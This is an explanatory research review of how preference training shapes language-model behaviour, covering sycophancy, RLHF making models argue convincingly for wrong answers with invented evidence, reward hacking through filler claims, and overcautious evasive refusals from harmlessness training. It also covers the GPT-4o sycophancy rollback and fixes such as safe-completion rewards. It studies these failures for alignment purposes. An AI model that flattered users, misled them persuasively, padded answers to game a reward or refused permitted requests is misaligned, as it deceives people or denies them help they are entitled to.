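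A reward model can also come to favor long answers even when raters don't. Wu trained reward models on HH-RLHF with some of the labels swapped at random. When half were swapped, the labels carried no information about quality, yet the correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 to 0.39. A reward model trained on the original labels scored this model's pick from 64 answers no higher than a random pick. The corrupted model's own scores kept rising as the number of answers increased, so a developer watching only those scores would have thought the answers were steadily improving.

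### How training enlarges a small bias

A slight preference among raters can become a strong habit in the policy. If training finds the policy that earns the highest possible reward after the penalty for drift, that policy multiplies the original probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose every answer that agrees with a user's mistake earns Δ more than every answer that corrects it. Then

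$$\frac{P_{\text{after}}(\text{agree})}{P_{\text{after}}(\text{correct})} = \frac{P_{\text{before}}(\text{agree})}{P_{\text{before}}(\text{correct})} \times e^{\Delta/\beta}$$

If raters choose the agreeing answer 56% of the time, the Bradley-Terry formula gives Δ = 0.24. With β = 0.1, a policy that agreed half the time before training will agree 92% of the time afterward. If raters choose the correction 56% of the time, agreement falls to 8%. A model that was already accurate changes much less. If it agreed with the mistake once in a thousand answers before training, it would agree about once in ninety afterward.

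Because answers vary in quality, the kind of answer that raters prefer in most pairings may not be the kind that training favors. Suppose an answer that agrees with the user's mistake wins 55% of the time against each of nine corrections, but loses 95% of the time to a tenth, especially clear correction. The corrections' average reward is then 0.11 higher than the agreeing answer's, because the one heavy loss outweighs the nine narrow wins. Shapira and colleagues prove that this average difference, not the number of wins, determines whether light training increases or reduces agreement.

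They also tested the prediction by having a reward model pick the best of *n* answers. As *n* grew, the picks agreed with users' mistakes more often on prompts where agreement scored higher on average, and less often on the others. So the same reward model can make a policy more sycophantic on some questions and more truthful on others, and the overall effect depends on which questions users ask.

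Sharma and colleagues also found mixed results for Anthropic's models. Using Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers made the chosen answer less likely to adopt a user's wrong suggestion or repeat a user's mistake. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the model repeated users' mistakes more often, and its feedback on texts moved closer to users' own opinions of them. The model was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning, so preference training can't be the only cause.

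### Wrong answers that convince more people

A model can also mislead someone who has no opinion for it to agree with. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training makes a model more convincing without making it more accurate. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers, who could see the passage, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and they could run their own tests on it. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

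The team trained the reading model separately with two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of whether an answer and its argument were correct, and the other on Chatbot Arena preferences. For programs, the team rewarded passing the two easiest of a problem's tests, to imitate the few simple tests the students tended to write. The table compares people's judgments before and after training on 250 questions per task.

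| Source of the reward | Change in approval (points) | Judgments that were wrong | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading: correctness judgments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading: preferences | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming: two easy tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness did not improve much in any of the three cases. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that it fell by 1.8 points for the model trained on preferences.

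The reading models also invented evidence before training, but afterwards the inventions were more relevant and the arguments more consistent. One trained model's argument for a wrong answer included made-up economic statistics, which the reader cited as a reason to agree. Programs written after training were harder to follow, so students relied more on tests. One faulty program passed all the tests a student wrote but only 27% of the full set. Students spent slightly longer on these programs than on those written before training (558 seconds against 540), so they weren't making less effort.

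### When the model could not have known

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found a simpler explanation for much of this. During training on the reading task, the software cut the passages so short that the policy lacked the information to answer about 87% of the questions. The reward models never received the passages. Neither could distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so training could do little except make the arguments more persuasive. When they reran the original setup, the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

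Chandna and colleagues then repeated the preference-based version, this time giving both the policy and the reward model the full passages. They switched to a newer model, Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49%, about what guessing would give, to 72%. Most of the gain came from access to the text, since accuracy stayed close to chance when they kept the other changes but ran it without the full passages.

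*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes the original team's reply. The team argues that hiding the passage imitates raters who have no time to check a long source, and that many developers also cut texts short. This is a fair description of some rating work, but the original paper presented its methods as standard practice and didn't mention these limits, so its numbers are a poor guide to what preference training does when the evidence is available.

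The critics didn't repeat the human part of the study. Their model still got 28% of questions wrong, and those wrong answers might have become more convincing even as the number of errors fell. They also didn't retrain the programming model. About a third of its programming problems were missing some of their text, a milder flaw that the critics doubt explains most of the programming result.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

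In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several changes in the update, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company thought the user ratings had probably made the problem worse, since they can favor agreeable answers.

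An added reward doesn't have to be very large to have this effect. Suppose the main reward scores an honest criticism 0.5 above a flattering answer, while users rate the flattery 0.8 higher. If the main reward has a weight of 0.8 and the ratings 0.2, the criticism scores 0.24 higher overall. If the weights change to 0.6 and 0.4, the flattery scores 0.02 higher, and training starts to favor it.

OpenAI's checks before release had a similar gap. The small group of users who tried the update liked it, and the standard test results were good. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but none of the formal tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update because the users had liked it. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the failure to focusing too much on short-term feedback.

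This is the clearest case of the problem in a widely used product, but it is weak evidence about paid raters comparing answers. A thumbs-up is a user's reaction to a single answer, often about the user's own life or work. OpenAI also published no experiment that removed the ratings and kept the other changes, so how much the ratings contributed is unknown. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) does describe studies in which people rated sycophantic answers as better and were more willing to use the model again.

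### Telling raters that honesty counts

Preference training can also make models more truthful. To collect the HH-RLHF data, described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic asked crowdworkers to choose the "more helpful and honest" of two answers and told them that "lying isn't helpful". Training on these choices improved the larger models' scores on a multiple-choice version of *TruthfulQA*, and the gain grew with model size.

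Bai and colleagues think the instruction probably explains the gain in honesty, but they didn't train a model on choices made without it. They didn't expect the crowdworkers to check many facts, and the crowdworkers often chose answers containing web addresses that didn't work, even though they could have found the problem with one click. The larger trained models beat the untrained ones on every general language test in the study except TriviaQA, which tests factual recall. The instruction may have made models less likely to repeat popular misconceptions without teaching them more facts.

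The reward model chose the better answer in 86% of a set of test comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, but its three most confident mistakes all favored a polished, misleading answer over an admission of ignorance. In the worst case, a user asked how US presidential elections work, and the model strongly favored an answer that gave the total number of electors as 270 (it is 538) over one that said "I don't know". Anthropic's researchers had written the misleading answer, so it may have been unlike anything in the training data.

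Sharma and colleagues found their evidence for sycophancy in this dataset. The two results are compatible, because most *TruthfulQA* questions don't reveal what the user believes. A model could learn from these choices to avoid common myths but still agree with one when a user endorses it.

Better conditions for raters also help. Professional translators separated good work from bad far more clearly than crowdworkers, and raters who saw quotations from the web judged doubtful sentences more accurately. Time can matter a lot too. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, groups of three to five readers with no time limit set the official answers. Readers with three minutes were wrong about 40% of the time, even before the model had any preference training.

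Newer models vary widely in how sycophantic they are. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Opus, more than 3,000 prompts designed to invite undeserved agreement. The models gave it at rates from 0.2% to 48%. Adding a short profile of the user raised the rate by an average of 7 percentage points, with an increase of 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The researchers didn't trace these differences to the models' training, but the lowest rates show that a modern assistant can largely avoid sycophancy, at least on these prompts.

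### Preferences or unchecked judgments

Wen and colleagues' results suggest that the preference question itself did not cause the trouble, since asking about correctness did not prevent it. The share of wrong answers that readers approved rose by 24.1 percentage points after training on correctness judgments and by 23.5 after training on preferences. Neither reward model was given the passage, so this compares two kinds of uninformed judgment. For programs, the reward came from two easy tests rather than human opinion, and approval of wrong programs still rose by 18.3 points. When the team rewarded answers and programs that were actually correct, correctness improved and the wrong ones misled people much less often.

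Scores from automated judges can cause sycophancy too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model on scores from a language model that followed written criteria. One set of criteria, for "social harmony", rewarded answers that avoided contentious corrections even when the user was wrong. Across 20 values picked because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, criteria that promoted the value led to undeserved agreement in 39.9% of answers, compared with 36.9% for criteria that promoted its opposite. With 20 values picked at random, sometimes promoting the value led to more undeserved agreement and sometimes promoting its opposite did. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, argue that human ratings, AI ratings and automatic checks all reduce many goals to one score, so a model can find answers that score well without meeting the goals.

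Raters who don't check answers can therefore reward convincing errors, whether they are asked to find errors or to pick the better answer. Asking for the better answer also has a problem that checking doesn't fix, because a rater who knows an answer is wrong can still choose it for its style or because the user seemed to want it.

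## How penalising faults can produce evasive models

Raters who must report every false statement can't excuse a wrong date because they like the prose. But they will find few errors in an answer that says very little, so a model can avoid penalties by leaving out correct information as well as by being accurate. Anthropic had a version of this problem in 2022, when its raters were looking for harm rather than factual errors.

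### Choosing the more harmful answer

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. In the harmlessness task, they asked crowdworkers to provoke a model into harmful replies, for example by asking for help with a bank robbery, and then to choose the more harmful of two replies. The crowdworkers decided for themselves what counted as harmful. In training, the team treated the other reply as the better one. Most of their experiments used about 44,000 harmlessness comparisons and 96,000 helpfulness comparisons.

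Many early policies gave the same exaggerated replies to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed the slightest displeasure. Bai and colleagues think that "I can't answer that" was probably enough to earn a very good harmlessness score. Refusing is also easy to learn, because the policy only has to recognize a harmful request, whereas being helpful takes much more skill. Reward models trained mainly on either helpfulness or harmlessness labels did much worse than chance on the other set, so a model that had learned to identify the less harmful reply usually gave the less helpful one a higher score.

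Asking crowdworkers for the more harmful reply needn't change the label on any single pair, but the reply they chose also became the next step in the conversation. Suppose one reply explains why robbing a bank is a bad idea and the other starts planning the robbery. The crowdworker picks the plan and the conversation continues from there, so the data don't include any continuation of the explanation. A typical conversation had about four comparisons, so roughly three quarters of comparisons followed at least one such choice.

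As a result, according to Bai and colleagues, models learned from the data only what not to do. The data contained few examples of what the team calls "hostage negotiation", in which a model stays in the conversation, explains why a request is harmful and tries to talk the user out of it.

### Explanations for the evasiveness

Bai and colleagues attribute their model's evasiveness mainly to training too far on harmlessness and not far enough on helpfulness. The policy's harmlessness scores had reached the top of the range found in the comparison data, while its helpfulness scores were still in the ordinary part of their range. More harmlessness data of the same kind would not have helped much, because a policy that already refuses can hardly become less harmful. The team partly solved the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts. This fits their explanation, but the same change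 would also have helped if the harmlessness labels favored evasion, because it reduced those labels' influence.

In its next account, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic attributed evasiveness more to the raters' instructions. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues write that crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, and that the earlier instructions probably produced a lot of data favoring evasion. In the main text, they describe those instructions as asking for the "more harmless" reply, which doesn't match the earlier paper. They add in a footnote that asking for the more harmful reply may also have contributed.

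For new tests, the team told crowdworkers to prefer a thoughtful, transparent reply to an evasive one if both were similarly harmless. Under this instruction, the policy trained on human labels for both goals was rated less harmless late in training, and the team suspects this was because it was becoming more evasive. But the instruction applied only when crowdworkers compared trained models. The human labels used for training came from the earlier period, so the tests can't show whether the new instruction would have produced a less evasive policy. The crowdworkers in the new tests also came from a different company.

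In early trials, crowdworkers were sometimes confused when asked to provoke harmful behavior and then choose the least harmful reply, and they often made mistakes.

*Constitutional AI* also describes a model that was almost never evasive, even though its harmlessness labels came from questions about harm. A language model first criticized and rewrote its own harmful replies, and the team trained a new model on the rewrites. A language model then compared pairs of the new model's replies, using one of 16 principles each time. One principle was to choose the reply that was less harmful and that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. Asking about harm therefore doesn't always lead to evasion, but the rewrites were rarely evasive to begin with, so the comparisons probably included few bare refusals to reward. Too much training did make the model pad its replies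 to hostile prompts with phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

To separate the causes, a developer would have to train several policies on the same prompts and replies, changing only one factor at a time: the question put to raters, the instruction about evasion, or the share of helpfulness prompts. *Constitutional AI* simultaneously changed who supplied the labels, how the question was worded and which model training started from. Neither paper compares policies that differ only in what raters were asked.

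### When saying nothing pays

A simple calculation shows when a penalty for errors should make a policy stay silent. The thresholds in this section are illustrative calculations, not measurements. Suppose a policy earns +1 for a correct claim, −*k* for a wrong one and 0 for saying nothing. If it has a probability *p* of being right, making the claim earns on average

$$p - k(1-p)$$

This is above zero only if

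$$p > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

For *k* = 3, the threshold is 75%. A policy that assigns a 70% probability to the Suez Canal having opened in 1869 would do better to answer "I don't know", while one that assigns 90% would do better to give the date. A developer might want this behaviour, since the policy declines to answer only when its uncertainty is substantial.

If a model is penalised for false claims but not rewarded for correct ones, it never scores worse by staying silent. Silence scores zero, while a claim with probability *p* of being correct has an expected score of −*k*(1 − *p*), where *k* is the penalty for a false claim. That is never above zero, even when the model is 99% sure. Asking raters only to find false statements creates this incentive, because they find no faults in either a correct answer or an empty one. Asking for an overall score gives some protection, since raters mark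 refusals down heavily.

Common benchmarks create the opposite incentive. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out that most of them give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". This is the case of *k* = 0, where the threshold is zero and any guess is worth making. The team asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. A random guess at a birthday is right about once in 365 tries, so guessing gains a little on average under this scoring, but it would lose points on average if each wrong answer were penalised by a hundredth of a point.

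Kalai and colleagues recommend changing how the main benchmarks score uncertainty, rather than adding more tests for false claims. They suggest stating the penalty in the question, so that a model can tell how confident it needs to be. (They pair a threshold of 75% with a penalty of 2, but the formula above gives 3.)

### When raters make mistakes

These thresholds assume that raters judge every claim correctly. If a rater overlooks a false claim, the policy earns +1 for it, and if a rater flags a sound claim, the policy loses *k*. Let *h* be the share of false claims that raters report and *f* the share of sound claims that they wrongly report. As long as *h* is larger than *f*, the confidence a policy needs becomes

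$$p^* = \frac{h(1+k) - 1}{(1+k)(h-f)}$$

A result below 0 means that guessing is always worthwhile, and a result above 1 means that making a claim is never worthwhile. The table uses *k* = 3. Its last two rows describe raters with the same sensitivity, *d'* = 1, but different criteria.

| Rater | False claims reported | Sound claims flagged | Confidence needed to make a claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 75% |
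| Misses most errors | 30% | 0% | 17% |
| Finds every error but over-reports | 100% | 20% | 94% |
| *d'* = 1, cautious (*c* = 1) | 31% | 7% | 24% |
| *d'* = 1, unbiased (*c* = 0) | 69% | 31% | Claims never pay |

With this penalty, a policy always scores higher by guessing than by saying nothing if raters flag fewer than a quarter of false claims, and always scores higher by saying nothing if they flag more than a quarter of true ones. Telling raters to be more suspicious could therefore turn a policy that guesses freely into one that says nothing, even though the raters are no better at telling true claims from false ones. The developer could respond by lowering the penalty. For the unbiased rater in the last row, *k* = 1 brings the threshold back to 50%.

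Raters' mistakes can also depend on how a claim sounds. If every error that the crowdworkers reported in Hosking and colleagues' study was real, they caught 57% of the errors in cautious outputs and 9% of those in assertive ones. Suppose these rates apply to single claims and there are no false alarms. When *k* = 3, making a cautious claim then raises the expected reward only if the policy is more than 56% confident that the claim is correct, while making an assertive one raises it at any confidence level. With raters like these, a policy might learn to sound certain rather than to stay silent.

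A reward model adds another problem, because it may be unable to tell true claims from false ones. Suppose raters correctly mark 40% of the dates in answers about canals as false, but the reward model can't tell which ones are. It can only learn the average score, which with *k* = 3 is 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 for every date. The policy then learns to be evasive and leave out all dates, including those it would get right, even though the raters made no mistakes.

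It also matters whether raters judge whole answers or single claims. Suppose a policy assigns a 95% probability to each of ten independent claims, and a rater judges the whole answer faulty if any claim is false. The answer has about a 60% chance of being free of errors, so it earns −0.6 on average, compared with 0.8 for an answer with just one of the claims. If the rater judges each claim separately, the ten claims earn 8 points in total on average, and cutting any of them would lower the expected score.

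### Rewarding factual precision

Several teams have trained models with rewards for accuracy alone. They checked the claims with programs and language models, so their results show how a policy responds to the incentive but not how human raters would behave.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to write long answers to factual questions. A program split each answer into claims and searched Google for evidence, and a language model decided whether the evidence supported each claim. The simplest reward was close to factual precision, the share of claims with support:

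$$R = \frac{F}{T+1}$$

Here *F* is the number of supported claims and *T* the total number. Other versions added a reward for detail, which grew with the number of supported claims, or a reward for relevance, given if a language model rated the answer better than a reference model's. The table gives averages over six benchmarks. For the last column, GPT-4o compared the answers with the original model's.

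| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50% by definition |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
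| All three, higher weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding only precision increased precision by 24.7 percentage points, but GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers only 43.5% of the time. Chen and colleagues' explanation is that, although the answers contained more supported claims than before, some of these claims had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, they asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. An equivalent answer to the Suez question would describe the canal's route and the ships that use it without saying when it opened.

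The formula helps explain why the model padded its answers instead of making no claims. An answer with no claims scores 0, the lowest score a properly formatted answer can get. An answer with one supported claim scores 0.5, and one with 19 supported claims scores 0.95. The policy could avoid risky claims only by replacing them with safer ones, and the reward did not require the safer claims to answer the question.

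Training on pairs of answers didn't prevent the problem. Chen and colleagues also trained a model with direct preference optimization, using pairs of answers that were similar in length but where one had clearly higher precision. The model's precision rose by 22.8 points, but it won only 37.8% of comparisons. The pairs had the same format as ordinary preference data, but accuracy alone determined which answer was preferred. The judge's criteria may therefore affect evasiveness more than whether the judge compares answers or checks them one at a time.

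In a similar experiment at Baidu, answers did lose content. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with a reward for the average truthfulness of its claims, which another model scored. On questions drawn from Wikipedia, precision rose from 0.435 to 0.724, but recall, which depends on how many correct facts an answer contains, fell from 0.661 to 0.369. On two other benchmarks recall hardly changed, yet the trained model won only 36.8% and 15.3% of comparisons with the original. All the team's rewards also penalised excessive length, which may have contributed to the loss of content.

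Language models also judged answer quality in Chen and colleagues' study, and no human readers checked the results. The team considered human checking too expensive, citing an earlier estimate of $4 per answer.

### Filler and one-word answers

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (October 2026), Amatya, Setty and colleagues compared five methods for training models to be more accurate, including Chen and colleagues'. They applied all five to the same Llama model, and none made it substantially more accurate on a common set of tests.

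They use "filler" to mean claims that are true but don't address the request. For every method that wrote long answers, about two fifths of those answers contained filler, and Chen and colleagues' reward rose with the amount of it. The relevance term did not prevent this because it influenced the total much less than precision did.

This shows that the reward favors filler, but not that training created it. The untrained model padded its answers about as much as the model trained with Chen and colleagues' method. When Amatya and colleagues removed claims that a language model had classified as irrelevant, the average number of supported claims in a biography fell from 12.0 to 10.6 for the untrained model and from 10.1 to 9.0 for the trained one. They checked the removed claims by hand and found that only 55% were irrelevant, so the true amount of filler is probably lower. They also used much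 less training than the original study, so the model had less opportunity to exploit the reward.

A method called FAITH made answers extremely short. Its training examples were brief, and its reward model accepted any answer whose text appeared within the reference answer. Training reduced the average number of supported claims in a biography from 12.0 to 0.4, but the model still had the highest precision of any on this task. On a broader set of factual requests, counting answers with no claims as zero gave a precision of 10%, while leaving them out gave 78%.

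The FAITH model gave these short answers without refusing questions. It attempted all 1,000 questions in a test of obscure facts and got 4.9% right. Another method, FLAME, did increase refusals slightly, from 81.2% to 85.1% of the same questions. The model's accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 18.1% to 21.5%, but the number it got right fell from 34 to 32.

A third method, KnowRL, gives +2 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and +1 for declining, so answering has a higher expected reward than declining only when the model is more than 67% confident. In Amatya and colleagues' tests, training runs collapsed into refusing questions whenever they used the learning rate from the released code or skipped an initial stage in which the model imitated examples. Another run with the same reward ended with a refusal rate of 0.2%. The threshold describes the behavior the reward favors,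 but other details of training can determine whether the model learns that behavior.

### Counting omissions and refusals as faults

The simplest remedy is to add "refuses to answer" to the raters' list of faults. If a refusal costs *s* points, the confidence needed to make a claim falls to

$$p > \frac{k-s}{1+k}$$

With *k* = 3, a penalty of 1 for refusing lowers the threshold from 75% to 50%. If a refusal is penalised as heavily as a false claim, the threshold is zero and the policy should always guess. A checklist that gives the two faults equal weight would therefore recreate the incentive that Kalai and colleagues criticise. Raters can't solve this by excusing fair abstentions, because the text of a refusal doesn't show whether the model knew the answer.

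Li and colleagues estimated what the model knew by drawing eight answers to each question from the original model, extracting the claims, and keeping the important ones that Wikipedia supported. This gave them a checklist of facts that the model could evidently produce. During training, the policy lost reward for leaving out or contradicting anything on the list. For example, if the question was when the Suez Canal opened, "I'm not sure" would be penalised as an omission only if the original model had given 1869 in at least one of its eight answers.

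This measures evasion almost directly, although a model that gives the right year once in eight tries may have just guessed it. The best version weighted the checklist and truthfulness equally. On the Wikipedia questions, its recall was 0.681 and its precision 0.552, both higher than the original model's. It won 94.6% and 65.5% of comparisons on the two other benchmarks, compared with 36.8% and 15.3% when only truthfulness was rewarded.

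Raters can also count omissions, as Wu and colleagues' raters did, but putting too much weight on completeness leads to padded answers again. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical questions, each with a checklist of points for a good answer to satisfy. About 90% of the items in such checklists require something to be present, and only about 9% rule something out. The table compares several rewards. Coverage is the weighted share of the checklist that an answer satisfies, and precision is the share of its sentences that are both correct and necessary.

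| Reward | Coverage | Precision | Comparisons won against the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | – |
| Coverage only | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% |
| Coverage, with two added items against padding and errors | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% |
| Overall preference | 27.5% | 47.5% | 65.4% |
| Coverage and precision combined | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% |

Rewarding coverage alone made the answers almost four times as long, and they nearly always lost to the original model's. Adding two general items about faults to the checklist hardly helped, perhaps because a policy could still earn most of the reward from the other items. The combined reward was the harmonic mean of precision *P* and coverage *C*:

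$$R = \frac{2PC}{P+C}$$

A refusal scores zero because it covers nothing, and padding lowers *P*. To detect repetition, the team divided the credit for each point among the sentences that addressed it, so four sentences making the same point each received a quarter of the credit.

The row for overall preference is close to the comparison that is missing for human raters. The same language model graded answers for every reward, but for this one it compared each answer as a whole with one from the original model, considering coverage, necessity and accuracy. The model trained with the preference reward won almost as many comparisons as the one trained with the combined reward, and with 1,391 test questions the gap could be due to chance. The combined reward led to better coverage and precision, as expected, because it rewarded them directly. So asking for an overall preference can avoid both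 padding and excessive brevity if the instructions include these criteria, at least when the judge is a language model.

### Making refusals useful

For harmful requests, a reward can also distinguish good refusals from bad ones. OpenAI used to train its models to either comply with a request or refuse it, based on what the user seemed to intend. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) shows that this made refusals depend too much on wording. OpenAI's o3 gave detailed instructions for igniting a firework material from a distance when the request read like a technical exercise, but refused outright when a request for the same information was worded slightly more suspiciously.

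The newer method, safe-completion training, judges the reply instead of the user's intent. One reward model scores how safe the reply is, *s*, and another how helpful it is, *h*, both from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

$$r = h \times s$$

A reply can score high on helpfulness by doing what the user asked, or by explaining a refusal and offering safe alternatives. Suppose a bare refusal scores 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, general safety advice scores 0.6 and 1, and full dangerous instructions score 1 and 0. Multiplying the two scores gives rewards of 0.1, 0.6 and 0, so the bare refusal gets one sixth of the reward for the advice. If the developer added the scores, the refusal would get 1.1 and the advice 1.6, so the refusal would get more than two thirds of the reward for the better reply.

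Yuan and colleagues tested the method on two models that differed only in their safety training, using about 9,000 prompts from real ChatGPT conversations. The model with safe-completion training was safer on requests that could have harmless or harmful uses, and about equally safe on clearly malicious ones. Its safe replies were also more helpful. The team measured helpfulness only for replies judged safe, so the two models' scores came from somewhat different sets of replies. The new training also used different example answers, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from multiplying the scores. OpenAI used the method for GPT-5, and *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of research on training models to give explanations and safer alternatives instead of bare refusals.

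The same formula would work less well for factual questions. Suppose a correct date earns 1, a wrong date earns 0, and "I'm not sure, but an encyclopedia will have the date" earns 0.2 for being slightly helpful. The policy should then guess whenever it is more than 20% sure, because a wrong date scores only 0.2 less than abstaining. Raising the reward for abstaining to 0.75 would restore the 75% threshold, but a policy that was certain of the date would then gain only 0.25 by giving it. That gain would disappear if raters wrongly failed a quarter of the correct answers.
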